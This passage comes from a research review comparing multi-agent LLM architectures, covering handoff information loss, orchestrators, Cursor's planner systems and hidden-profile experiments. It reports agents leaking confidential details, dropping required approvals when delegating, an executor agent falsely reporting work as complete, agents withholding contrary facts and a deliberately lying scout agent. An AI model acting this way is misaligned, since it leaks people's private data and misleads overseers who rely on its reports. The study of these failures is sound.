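| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

With only 25 words available, the models omitted between 25% and 39% of the limiting phrases entirely, but none of the needed facts. That is very little space, and at 40 words GPT-5-mini still scored 0.919 for the phrases. However, the pattern also appeared outside the researchers' own scenarios. In 493 records from an existing privacy benchmark, compression reduced the score for limiting phrases to 0.28.

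Wang and colleagues then gave a second agent handoffs that all contained the sensitive detail and differed only in the restriction. Each figure is the number of outputs, out of 48, in which a word-matching program found the agent had disclosed the detail.

| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
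| A polite request not to disclose it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| A statement that it is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Disclosures dropped most between a vague appeal to discretion and a request that mentioned disclosure. A second detector, which also looked for paraphrases, found more disclosures in most cases but the same overall pattern. A summary that shortens "do not disclose the appointment" to "use discretion" removes most of the protection, even though it may look like a reasonable paraphrase.

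Agents also disclosed sensitive details without a handoff. In a separate test, a single agent with the full conversation, including the restrictions, did so in 20 of 48 outputs with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek. In the comparable handoff test with an explicit restriction, the figures were 2 and 1. A short message with a clear instruction can be safer than a long record in which the same instruction is harder to notice.

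The forms in a fixed workflow can include such instructions. When every fact came with a field listing who was allowed to see it, disclosures fell to zero for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek and to 4 of 48 for Qwen. The researchers filled in the fields from their own answer key, so the test doesn't show that an agent could do so reliably. The entries also have to be correct, because when 30% were wrong, GPT-5-mini disclosed the detail in 11 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 15. When the researchers reversed the permissions, the figures rose to 44 and 38.

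In a longer chain, the restrictions can keep disappearing. When each agent recalled only part of the previous handoff, the score for limiting phrases fell by 0.381 for GPT-5-mini and 0.277 for DeepSeek between the first and third handoffs. When each agent had the whole previous handoff, the score did not clearly decline. Disclosures did not rise steadily along the chain, because later agents sometimes dropped the sensitive detail too.

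### How often do agents fail this way?

Experiments that change one message show what a bad handoff can do, but not how often bad handoffs cause failures. The best-known attempt to count failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected more than 1,600 traces, which are records of complete runs, from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, which have fixed stages. They read a smaller set closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results.

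Three people independently labelled 15 of the traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled traces on a larger scale, so the 0.88 does not measure the accuracy of all 1,600 labels.

Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3% of the failures. Some sources give 37%, which comes from an earlier version of the study with just over 200 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the results of that version: 41.8% for design, 36.9% for misalignment and 21.3% for checking.

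Neither figure measures the share of failures caused by information lost in handoffs. The misalignment group includes failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), but also cases where an agent drifts from the task or acts against its own reasoning. A workflow that gives a stage too little information might be counted as a design failure instead. The models, with GPT-4o among the main ones, were also old by late 2026, so the percentages may not describe current systems.

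The study also found that multi-agent frameworks failed 41% to 87% of benchmark tasks, depending on the framework, in areas such as programming and mathematics. These figures don't measure how often companies' working systems fail, but they are the source of a popular claim that 41% to 87% of multi-agent systems fail in production. Intelligibberish's *Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail Up to 87% of the Time* (2026) presents the range as "production data", and Tech for Dev says that systems fail at these rates in production. The frameworks ran on different benchmarks, so comparing the highest and lowest rates means little.

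A failure can be common without being harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents running on newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs, but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checking was a much better sign of failure, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. It was also the best sign of failure with Kimi K2 (83% and 43%) and GPT-OSS-120B (94% and 50%).

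A checking stage can miss faults because it reads the work it is supposed to check. Bu and colleagues cite an experiment by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) in which a language model wrote tests for software. The tests detected 25% of the faults when the model wrote them independently of the code, but 14% when it wrote them after the code. For a fixed workflow, this suggests giving the testing stage the original requirements and having it write its tests before it sees the code.

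Stronger models have not removed the need for such checks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The agents worked for different people or organisations and were not stages of a fixed workflow. When they delegated work, they often dropped or altered limits such as a maximum price or a required approval. The study found no case in which an agent went back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim.

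## What does a central orchestrator add, and what does it cost?

An orchestrator can adjust work in progress to account for a fact that a fixed workflow has no place for. If a web-shop worker reports the rule about the billing table, the orchestrator can add it to the invoicing worker's assignment or postpone that part of the job. But it works from reports, so it can't pass on a rule that they leave out.

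### How an orchestrator runs a job

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes one such system in detail. A lead agent plans how to answer a user's research question. It saves the plan outside its context, because the program cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens. It then starts several workers, usually three to five at once, each with its own context window. Each worker searches, judges the results, refines its next query and finally returns its findings. The lead combines the findings and decides whether anything is missing. If so, it starts more workers or changes the plan. At the end, a separate citation agent reads the sources and the finished report to work out where each citation belongs.

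The quality of the results depends heavily on how the lead writes the workers' assignments. At first, Anthropic's lead wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. All three had followed their instructions, so Anthropic had the lead give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its part of the task.

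The lead also needed rules for how many workers to use, since early versions started as many as 50 for simple questions. The later guidelines are one agent with three to ten tool calls for finding a fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research.

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the task among workers, which found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one source at a time, and failed.

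These systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore combines the effects of having an orchestrator and of reading and thinking more. Anthropic also warned that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work. At the time, it thought most coding offered less scope for parallel work than research.

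### What the orchestrator can see

The orchestrator reads all the workers' reports, which no worker does. It can therefore detect contradictions, such as when one worker reports that the billing table is frozen until Friday and another has scheduled a change to it for Thursday. It can also detect gaps, such as a customer database that no worker has reported on. In both cases, it can send a worker back to the source for new evidence.

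The orchestrator can find a contradiction only when two reports cover the same point. A tidy division of work avoids that overlap, because duplicated reading takes extra compute. If only one worker opens the accounts note and leaves it out, the report on the database still looks complete, and no other report contradicts it.

Suppose each worker that reads the note has probability q of leaving it out. If k workers read it and their omissions are independent, the orchestrator never hears of the rule with probability

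chance that every report omits the rule = qᵏ

If each worker has a 20% chance of omitting a restriction (q = 0.2) and omissions are independent, the chance that all of them omit it is 4% with two workers and 0.8% with three. The real benefit is probably smaller, since workers that run on the same model with similar instructions may well omit the same things. If they always do, the chance stays at 20% however many workers there are. An orchestrator could save money by requesting a second reading only where a restriction is likely, but it would have to predict where that is.

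Reports can also hide the quality of their evidence. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of the research agents chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs with better information. In a report, a claim from such a website can look as solid as one from a paper. Anthropic added advice about source quality to the agents' prompts, which addresses the problem when the agents choose what to read.

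Even a complete report can arrive too late, for instance after the invoicing worker has changed the billing table. In the June 2025 system, the lead waited for a whole group of workers to finish before continuing. It couldn't redirect a worker halfway through, and the workers couldn't warn one another. Anthropic expected that letting the lead and its workers run at the same time would eventually be worth the added difficulty of coordinating results and keeping them consistent.

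For some kinds of output, Anthropic recommends bypassing the lead. A worker saves its code, report or chart to a file and sends the lead a short reference to it. This saves the tokens needed to copy long outputs from one context to another, and it avoids a "game of telephone" because the final reader can open the worker's own version instead of relying on the lead's retelling.

If the worker saves the accounts note itself, a later agent that opens the file can recover the rule even if the worker's summary omitted it. If the worker saves only the summary, opening the file protects the later agent against mistakes made in retelling, but not against the original omission.

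### Five structures on matched budgets

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of these structures, first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026. It covers 260 configurations of five structures, six benchmarks and nine models, with one model missing from two of the benchmarks. Every structure had the same tools and prompts.

In the independent system, three agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised system, an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds. In the decentralised system, three peers debate for three rounds. The hybrid system adds some messages between workers to the centralised design.

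| Structure | Mean success | Extra turns | Context omission | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 15.8–25.2% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 24.1% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 11.2% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 8.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | no figure | 5.1 |

The study measures overhead by the number of extra turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. The centralised system needed 27.7 turns on average, while the single agent needed 7.2 and solved about as many tasks. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, but they also report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised system. Since the success rates were nearly equal, both statements can be true only if the matched budget left out some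 tokens, perhaps those in messages between agents.

Context omission means failing to use a fact, relationship or circumstance that the agents had already established and now needed. The centralised system had the lowest rate, at 8.3%. Kim and colleagues call this a reduction of 66.8%, measured from the top of the single agent's range. Measured from the bottom, the reduction is about 47%. The centralised system also had the lowest rate of logical contradictions (9.1%, against 11.5% for the decentralised system and 12.3–18.7% for the single agent). An agent that sees all the reports should be best at catching both kinds of error. However, the centralised system did not have the highest success rate.

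The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |
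| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 32.2 |

The mean success rates for the single agent and the centralised system in the first table match the average of only the first four benchmarks. Averaging all six gives about 45.5% for the single agent, 43.9% for the centralised system and 46.1% for the decentralised one. The order stays the same, but the centralised system looks slightly worse.

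The study's biggest gain was on financial analysis, where using an orchestrator raised performance from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. One worker could examine news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, and none had to wait for the others. The biggest loss was on the Minecraft tasks, where performance fell by 70.0% with independent agents and by 50.3% with an orchestrator.

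To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The centralised system assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup was quick and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do, while the other two used tokens and added messages.

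The best-supported pattern is that extra agents help little once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The office tasks were an exception, as the decentralised system gained 5.6% even though the single agent already solved 62.9%. The results for software repair and command-line work are imprecise because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

All nine models are old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues also tested three slightly newer models on web research. The centralised system solved 48% of the tasks with GPT-5.2, compared with 45% for a single agent. The figures were 44% and 36% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and 48% and 34% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The formula they had fitted to the earlier results predicted that the hybrid would be best with all three models, but it wasn't best with any of them. They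 also tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on the software repair and command-line tasks, where no multi-agent structure did better than the single agent.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The figures in the last column of the first table, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 with an orchestrator, can't be multiples of the single agent's task failure rate. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%.

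For failed tasks, the study uses a simple ratio:

task-level error factor = failure rate of the multi-agent system / failure rate of the single agent

Kim and colleagues put this factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The mean success rates give a factor of 1.18 (0.630 / 0.534) for independent agents, 1.01 for the centralised system and 0.98 for the decentralised one.

The figure of 17.2 instead estimates how much extra computation results when coordination between agents fails. Kim and colleagues derived it from the tokens in execution traces. In their statistical model, this trace-level factor did not significantly predict performance (p = 0.658, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate had a p-value of 0.022, but was not significant after correction for the number of effects they tested.

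The test was weak because the researchers used one value per structure on all six benchmarks, so the factor took only five different values. But comparing two rows supports the same conclusion. The decentralised system had a trace-level factor of 7.8, against 4.4 for the centralised one, and still had the highest mean success. The study's omission rates are better evidence than the 17.2 figure that an orchestrator helps to preserve information.

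### When every agent has the same information

An orchestrator can gather facts that are spread among its workers. In a May 2026 experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested what it adds when every agent can look up the same data. All five structures used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools. The task was to forecast the outcomes of 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the questions were settled after the model's training data ended, and the agents could not search the web.

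The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Structure | Brier score | Calibration error | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of three stages | 0.153 | 0.013 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
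| Independent agents, averaged | 0.159 | 0.020 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | 0.026 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

No two structures differed significantly. On the 94 questions that all five completed, the orchestrator and the independent agents differed by 0.0002, so it would take more than a million questions to tell them apart reliably. But the orchestrator cost three times as much. Most of the cost came from agents rereading the same material, so a program that reuses text already sent to the model could reduce the difference in cost.

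Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted in writing that an orchestrator would be well calibrated, meaning that events it assigned a 70% probability would happen about 70% of the time. They expected its final review to correct overconfident specialists. Instead, its calibration error was the second highest. They suggest that uncertainty about how far to trust the specialists made the orchestrator's probabilities less accurate. With only about ten questions in each probability range, chance could also explain the result.

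One question shows a possible benefit of keeping workers apart. The question was whether the oil price would reach a certain level in April, and it did. The orchestrator estimated the chance at 55% and the independent agents at 58%, while the groups whose members read and revised one another's answers estimated it at 12% and 15%. This was one of the three questions with the most disagreement, so it illustrates a risk of discussion but doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

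The experiment fixed what each agent could find out, but not how much computation each structure used. The orchestrator used more tokens and still did no better than averaging. An orchestrator has more to contribute in the financial tasks of Kim and colleagues, which required agents to find and combine information from many documents.

### Can a central agent correct a faulty worker?

An older experiment seems to support central control more strongly. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages directly. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones.

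The systems also differed in how many agents did the same job. In one of the two hierarchical systems, two debaters answered the same question and a judge chose between them, so the judge usually had a sound answer to compare with the faulty one. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that receives several versions of an answer. An orchestrator that gives each worker a different part of a task doesn't have several versions to compare.

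Other structures can get much of the same benefit. When Huang and colleagues told every agent to question the messages it received and added an inspector to correct those messages, one linear and one flat system recovered up to 96.4% of the performance they had lost.

### Cursor's move from equal agents to planners

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, organised hundreds of agents on one software project. At first, all agents had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its entry. A lock was supposed to let only one agent at a time change the file, but agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three.

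Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts. So Cursor divided the agents into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without coordinating with other workers. After each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. In about a week, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser.

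Cursor also had problems with a single central agent. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's February follow-up, describes a version with an "executor" that planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged changes and decided when the project was finished. It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and reported that the work was complete when it wasn't. Cursor replaced it with a tree of planners. The top planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part further.

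When a worker finishes, it sends one handoff to the planner that requested the task. The handoff contains results, concerns, departures from the plan and other findings, so it can include something like the billing rule. But workers don't know about the larger system, and the rule may matter to a worker in another branch. To reach that worker, the rule has to pass through two subplanners and the top planner, which takes four handoffs. If each handoff preserves the rule with probability 0.95, it arrives about 81% of the time, compared with 90% for two handoffs under a single orchestrator. Recording the rule in the shared code would avoid these handoffs.

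Cursor also tried an "integrator" agent that checked and merged every change. It held up the project because hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it. Requiring every change to be free of errors caused similar delays, because a small mistake could stop all work while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady after Cursor dropped the requirement, and suggests a final round of repairs before release.

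Planners did not prevent agents from duplicating work in Cursor's earlier system. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compares that system with a new one on rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. In the old system, planners unaware of each other designed the same component twice. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced 54 code packages, including three for the database language SQL, while the new system produced nine in total. The old run had more than 70,000 conflicts between changes before Cursor paused it in its second hour, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

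After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden set of tests, depending on the models, while the old system passed between 11% and 77%. Both had planners, so something else must explain the improvement. In the new system, planners had to make sure that no two branches decided the same question. Agents recorded design decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision contained a reference that the compiler checked. If planners unknowingly contradicted each other, another agent reconciled the documents.

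The new system also brought back some central help with merging. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but by July Cursor had found that they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves these conflicts. Unlike the integrator, it acts only when changes conflict, so other work doesn't have to wait for it.

Reviewers also checked the work, some reading a worker's full history, some only its output and some only the code. Lin reports that no single reviewer caught everything but that together they caught more, and suspects that review was a major reason for the quality of the results. Cursor introduced all these changes together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

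Strong planners allowed Cursor to use cheaper workers. A run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 model as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. All the new runs eventually passed every test.

Kim and colleagues found that on web research, a strong model was more useful as a worker than as the orchestrator. This held for all three pairings of a strong and a weak model from the same company. With Claude models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator solved 42% of the tasks, while the reverse arrangement solved 37%. The tasks may explain why Cursor's result was different. Cursor's planners could write explicit instructions from a complete manual, and the compiler could reject some of the workers' mistakes. In web research, the workers have to recognise important facts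 themselves. If a weak worker overlooks one, it will be missing from the report, and even a strong orchestrator can't use it.

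## How well do agents without a leader pool what each one knows?

In a peer team, no agent is responsible for reading every report or asking for missing information. When the facts needed for a decision are spread among the members, an agent must notice that something only it knows is relevant and send it to the others. They must then give it proper weight, even if everything else they have read supports a different conclusion. Chu and Shen call these requirements selection and utilisation.

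### A hidden profile with four agents

Social psychologists have studied this problem in groups of people since the 1980s, using a task called a hidden profile. In this task, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice, and facts held by single members reveal the right one.

Suppose four peers working on the web shop must choose between two address-checking services, Alder and Birch, and each advantage counts equally. All four know that Alder is cheaper, faster and better documented, and that Birch covers more countries. Each also knows one advantage of Birch that the others don't. One knows that it works with the invoicing software, another that it has had no outages, a third that it corrects misspelt street names, and the last that its licence lets the shop store the results.

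| Facts | For Alder | For Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all four agents | 3 | 1 |
| Known to only one agent | 0 | 4 |
| Seen by each agent at the start | 3 | 2 |
| All facts together | 3 | 5 |

Each agent initially prefers Alder by three facts to two, so a vote before any discussion is unanimous and wrong. All four votes rest on the same three facts, so their agreement is not strong evidence for Alder.

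One message isn't enough to change the result. When the first agent shares its private fact, the other three have a tie, but the speaker still has three facts for Alder and two for Birch. After a second agent speaks, the two who haven't spoken have more facts for Birch, and the two speakers have a tie. All four have more facts for Birch only after three of them have spoken. A team that stops as soon as everyone agrees would stop before then, because all four agents favour Alder at the start.

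### Do agents volunteer what only they know?

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. They all know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, and that both have supplies or shelter. North Hill looks worse because there is a mudslide on its walking trails and its school offers little privacy.

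The private facts rule out the first two places. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. An agent that knows only about the fire can't tell that the fire concerns the tunnel, so it may leave out a decisive fact that looks irrelevant to it.

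The agents don't know that each of them has different information. Across 15 models, teams chose correctly in 30.1% of cases after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were correct in 80.7%. The best team, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%.

People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion closed about half the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1.

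Li and colleagues tested whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to combine them by having the program add everything each agent knew to that agent's first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models could combine the facts once they had them, so most of the earlier errors came from facts that no agent had mentioned.

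GPT-4.1 agents that were simply told to share all their information reached only 46.7% accuracy on the three original tasks. A more specific procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Three models using this procedure scored between 72.7% and 80.0% on the 18 tasks. The improvement may be smaller elsewhere, because ordinary discussion did unusually badly on this sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark without any special procedure.

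In the address-checking example, asking the agents for a reason against Alder would prompt each one to mention its private fact. This might help less in the example of the fire and the truck, where agents first have to learn which facts belong together.

More discussion does not reliably improve results. GPT-4.1 did worse after 20 rounds than after 15, although the difference was within the margin of error. Discussion also seemed to help larger teams less, improving accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in teams of three but by only 0.6 in teams of seven. However, most team sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks, and teams of six did better than teams of five.

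### When agents know that the pieces are scattered

A team may do better if its members know from the start that each has only part of the data. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with 30 computing tasks and teams of 2 to 100 agents. The agents knew what they had to compute and could decide what to send and to whom.

The tasks have three levels, according to how much the agents need to communicate:

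- **Level I** tasks need one result from each agent, such as the largest number in its share of the data. One agent can collect these results and find the overall maximum.
- **Level II** tasks mostly need exchanges between neighbours. To compute a running total, for example, each agent needs the total from the agent before it.
- **Level III** tasks, such as sorting all the data, can require information from every agent to reach every other agent.

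The table compares GPT-OSS-120B teams with a single agent that has all the data. Each cell gives the single agent's success rate, then the team's, and then, in brackets, the share of the single agent's success that the team lost.

| Team size | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% → 82.0% (15%) | 90.0% → 62.0% (31%) | 80.0% → 41.0% (49%) |
| 10 | 76.7% → 51.3% (33%) | 73.3% → 22.0% (70%) | 60.0% → 9.0% (85%) |
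| 50 | 33.3% → 18.0% (46%) | 30.0% → 6.0% (80%) | 26.7% → 0% (100%) |

The amount of data grew with the team, so the single agent also did worse in the lower rows. With fifty agents on Level III, the 100% loss is a drop from the single agent's 26.7% to zero. Even so, the teams did worse than a single agent that was itself doing poorly, although dividing the data was supposed to help with jobs too large for one context.

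Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather information but fail to integrate it. Part of their evidence is a score that gives credit for partly correct answers. On Level I, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88.0% on this score but had a success rate of 62.0%. A nearly correct answer suggests that an agent had most of the data, but the agent may still have been missing some.

The logs only partly support the researchers' conclusion. In 28.6% of about 300 runs, an agent received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer. But the most common failure was in gathering information. In 37.2% of runs, an agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough of the others. One contacted 28 of 100 agents and answered 208, when the correct answer was 114. In 29.9% of runs, which overlap with the other two groups, the agents disagreed about the answer.

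The tests covered only three models, all open-weight. How the agents communicated made less difference than the level of the task. DeepSeek did best when every message went to all agents, GPT-OSS did best with private messages, and neither did best with shared files.

### Where a pair loses the answer

Two agents are easier to study than fifty, because one can follow the whole conversation. In August 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave 11 models 32 puzzles that a single agent could solve with the complete information. They then split each puzzle between two copies of the model, so that neither half was enough. The collaboration tax is the difference in score:

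tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two agents with half each

Working together instead of alone lowered scores most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path across a grid when each agent has part of the map. Scores fell less on questions about relationships, and least on puzzles in which an assignment had to satisfy several constraints. This order was the same for all 11 models. Weaker models lost more, and the weakest lost about half of the score they achieved alone.

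Sun and colleagues looked for four things in each conversation:

1. **Grounding:** can every claim be traced to something one of the agents was given?
2. **Querying:** does at least one agent ask the other for a specific fact?
3. **Integration:** does an agent set out the combined facts from both halves before proposing the decisive step?
4. **Re-derivation:** does the agent receiving the answer work it out again before accepting it?

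Successful pairs did all four more often than unsuccessful ones, and integration was the best single predictor of the tax. If an agent misses one wall on a grid, every later step of the path can be wrong.

Adding an instruction for each stage to the prompt recovered about 38% (±14 percentage points) of the tax. The most important instruction depended on the type of puzzle. For spatial puzzles, removing the instruction about re-derivation eliminated nearly all of the improvement. For questions about relationships, the most important instruction was to make only claims that came from the supplied facts, and for constraint puzzles it was to ask the partner questions. Short instructions can therefore help, but a designer may need to know where a team is going wrong to choose the right ones.

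A strong partner can partly make up for a weak one. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93 out of 1, and two copies of GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.35. Pairs with one of each scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model started.

### Persuading a majority

An agent that mentions the decisive fact may still fail to change the team's decision. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports hidden-profile experiments on choices such as whom to hire or which property to buy. Groups of four discussed two options and then voted. In groups using Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups using the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

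Most of the models did worse than the 50% a group would get by tossing a coin. This makes sense in a hidden profile, because the shared facts point to the wrong option and agents can repeat them until everyone agrees. Anthropic notes that agents either never mentioned their private facts or didn't press them once a consensus had formed, but it doesn't report how often each happened.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe mathematically how a correct minority can win or disappear. In their model, each agent has a private answer and sees the answers several others have stated. If its own answer differs from that of the majority it sees, it states the majority's answer instead with probability c. If it does so, it then adopts that answer privately with probability a. An agent that states its own view may reconsider after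 seeing disagreement. The net correction rate γ measures how much more often reconsidering moves agents to the right answer than away from it.

When almost everyone is wrong, the correct minority grows if

(1 − c) × γ > c × a

The left side is the gain from open disagreement, and the right side is the loss from agents that give in and come to accept the majority's answer. Rearranging gives a limit on how often agents can hide their disagreement:

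c < γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is about 55%. Above it, a small correct minority shrinks from round to round.

To estimate these rates, the researchers asked agents for an answer both privately and in the discussion. Across nine models, discussion helped less the further c was above the limit. Agents hid disagreement less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

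Models that reason before answering were more willing to disagree openly. But they also adopted the majority's answer more readily in private, and tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold those that didn't. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful. That result may depend on the format, in which agents could state only a recommendation and at most one private fact per round. They couldn't explain why a fact mattered, and reasoning might help most with that kind of explanation.

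Making agents state their private answers does not always help. When Mansuri and colleagues required this of four models, only GPT-4o-mini benefited. The other three were already giving the same answers in public as in private.

### A lone witness or a liar?

Anthropic's second experiment shows the danger of having agents trust individual reports more to stop them siding too easily with a majority. A listening agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said.

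Newer models were better at discounting the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' rate fell to about 62%.

A small calculation shows why no single level of trust works in both experiments. Suppose the shared facts make option B only 25% likely to be right. One agent then reports a fact that, if true, proves that B is right. Let t be the probability that the listener gives to the report being true. If it is false, the listener goes back to the shared facts, so

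probability that B is right = t + (1 − t) × 0.25

This is more than one half when t is above 1/3. In a hidden profile every report is true, so a sceptical listener with t below 1/3 wrongly sticks with the majority. If the report comes from the lying scout, the same scepticism protects the listener. Raising t for every report fixes the mistake in the hidden profile but leads the listener to believe the lying scout.

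The listener needs to treat a contradicted report differently from an unconfirmed one. If two scouts have seen the same road and contradict the liar, the listener has a reason to lower t. In a hidden profile, nobody confirms the private fact because nobody else has seen the evidence, so the lack of confirmation is no reason to think the fact is false. But the listener can't distinguish an honest agent with a private fact from a liar who claims to have seen something no one else could have seen.

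In August 2026, Yan, Yue and colleagues tested a similar case in *When Truth Is Distributed*. Five agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each had seen only some of the moves, but together they had enough information. Two had seen the last move. In half of the runs, one of these two lied, for example by inventing a later move. The other told the truth about what it had seen, but that didn't rule out a later move.

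When every agent was honest, a majority of the other four agents found the right place in 72.5% of runs. With one false witness, this fell to 14.2%. About half of the failures ended with a majority for the false location, and the rest ended without agreement on any location. The true report entered the discussion, but agents adopted the false one much more often.

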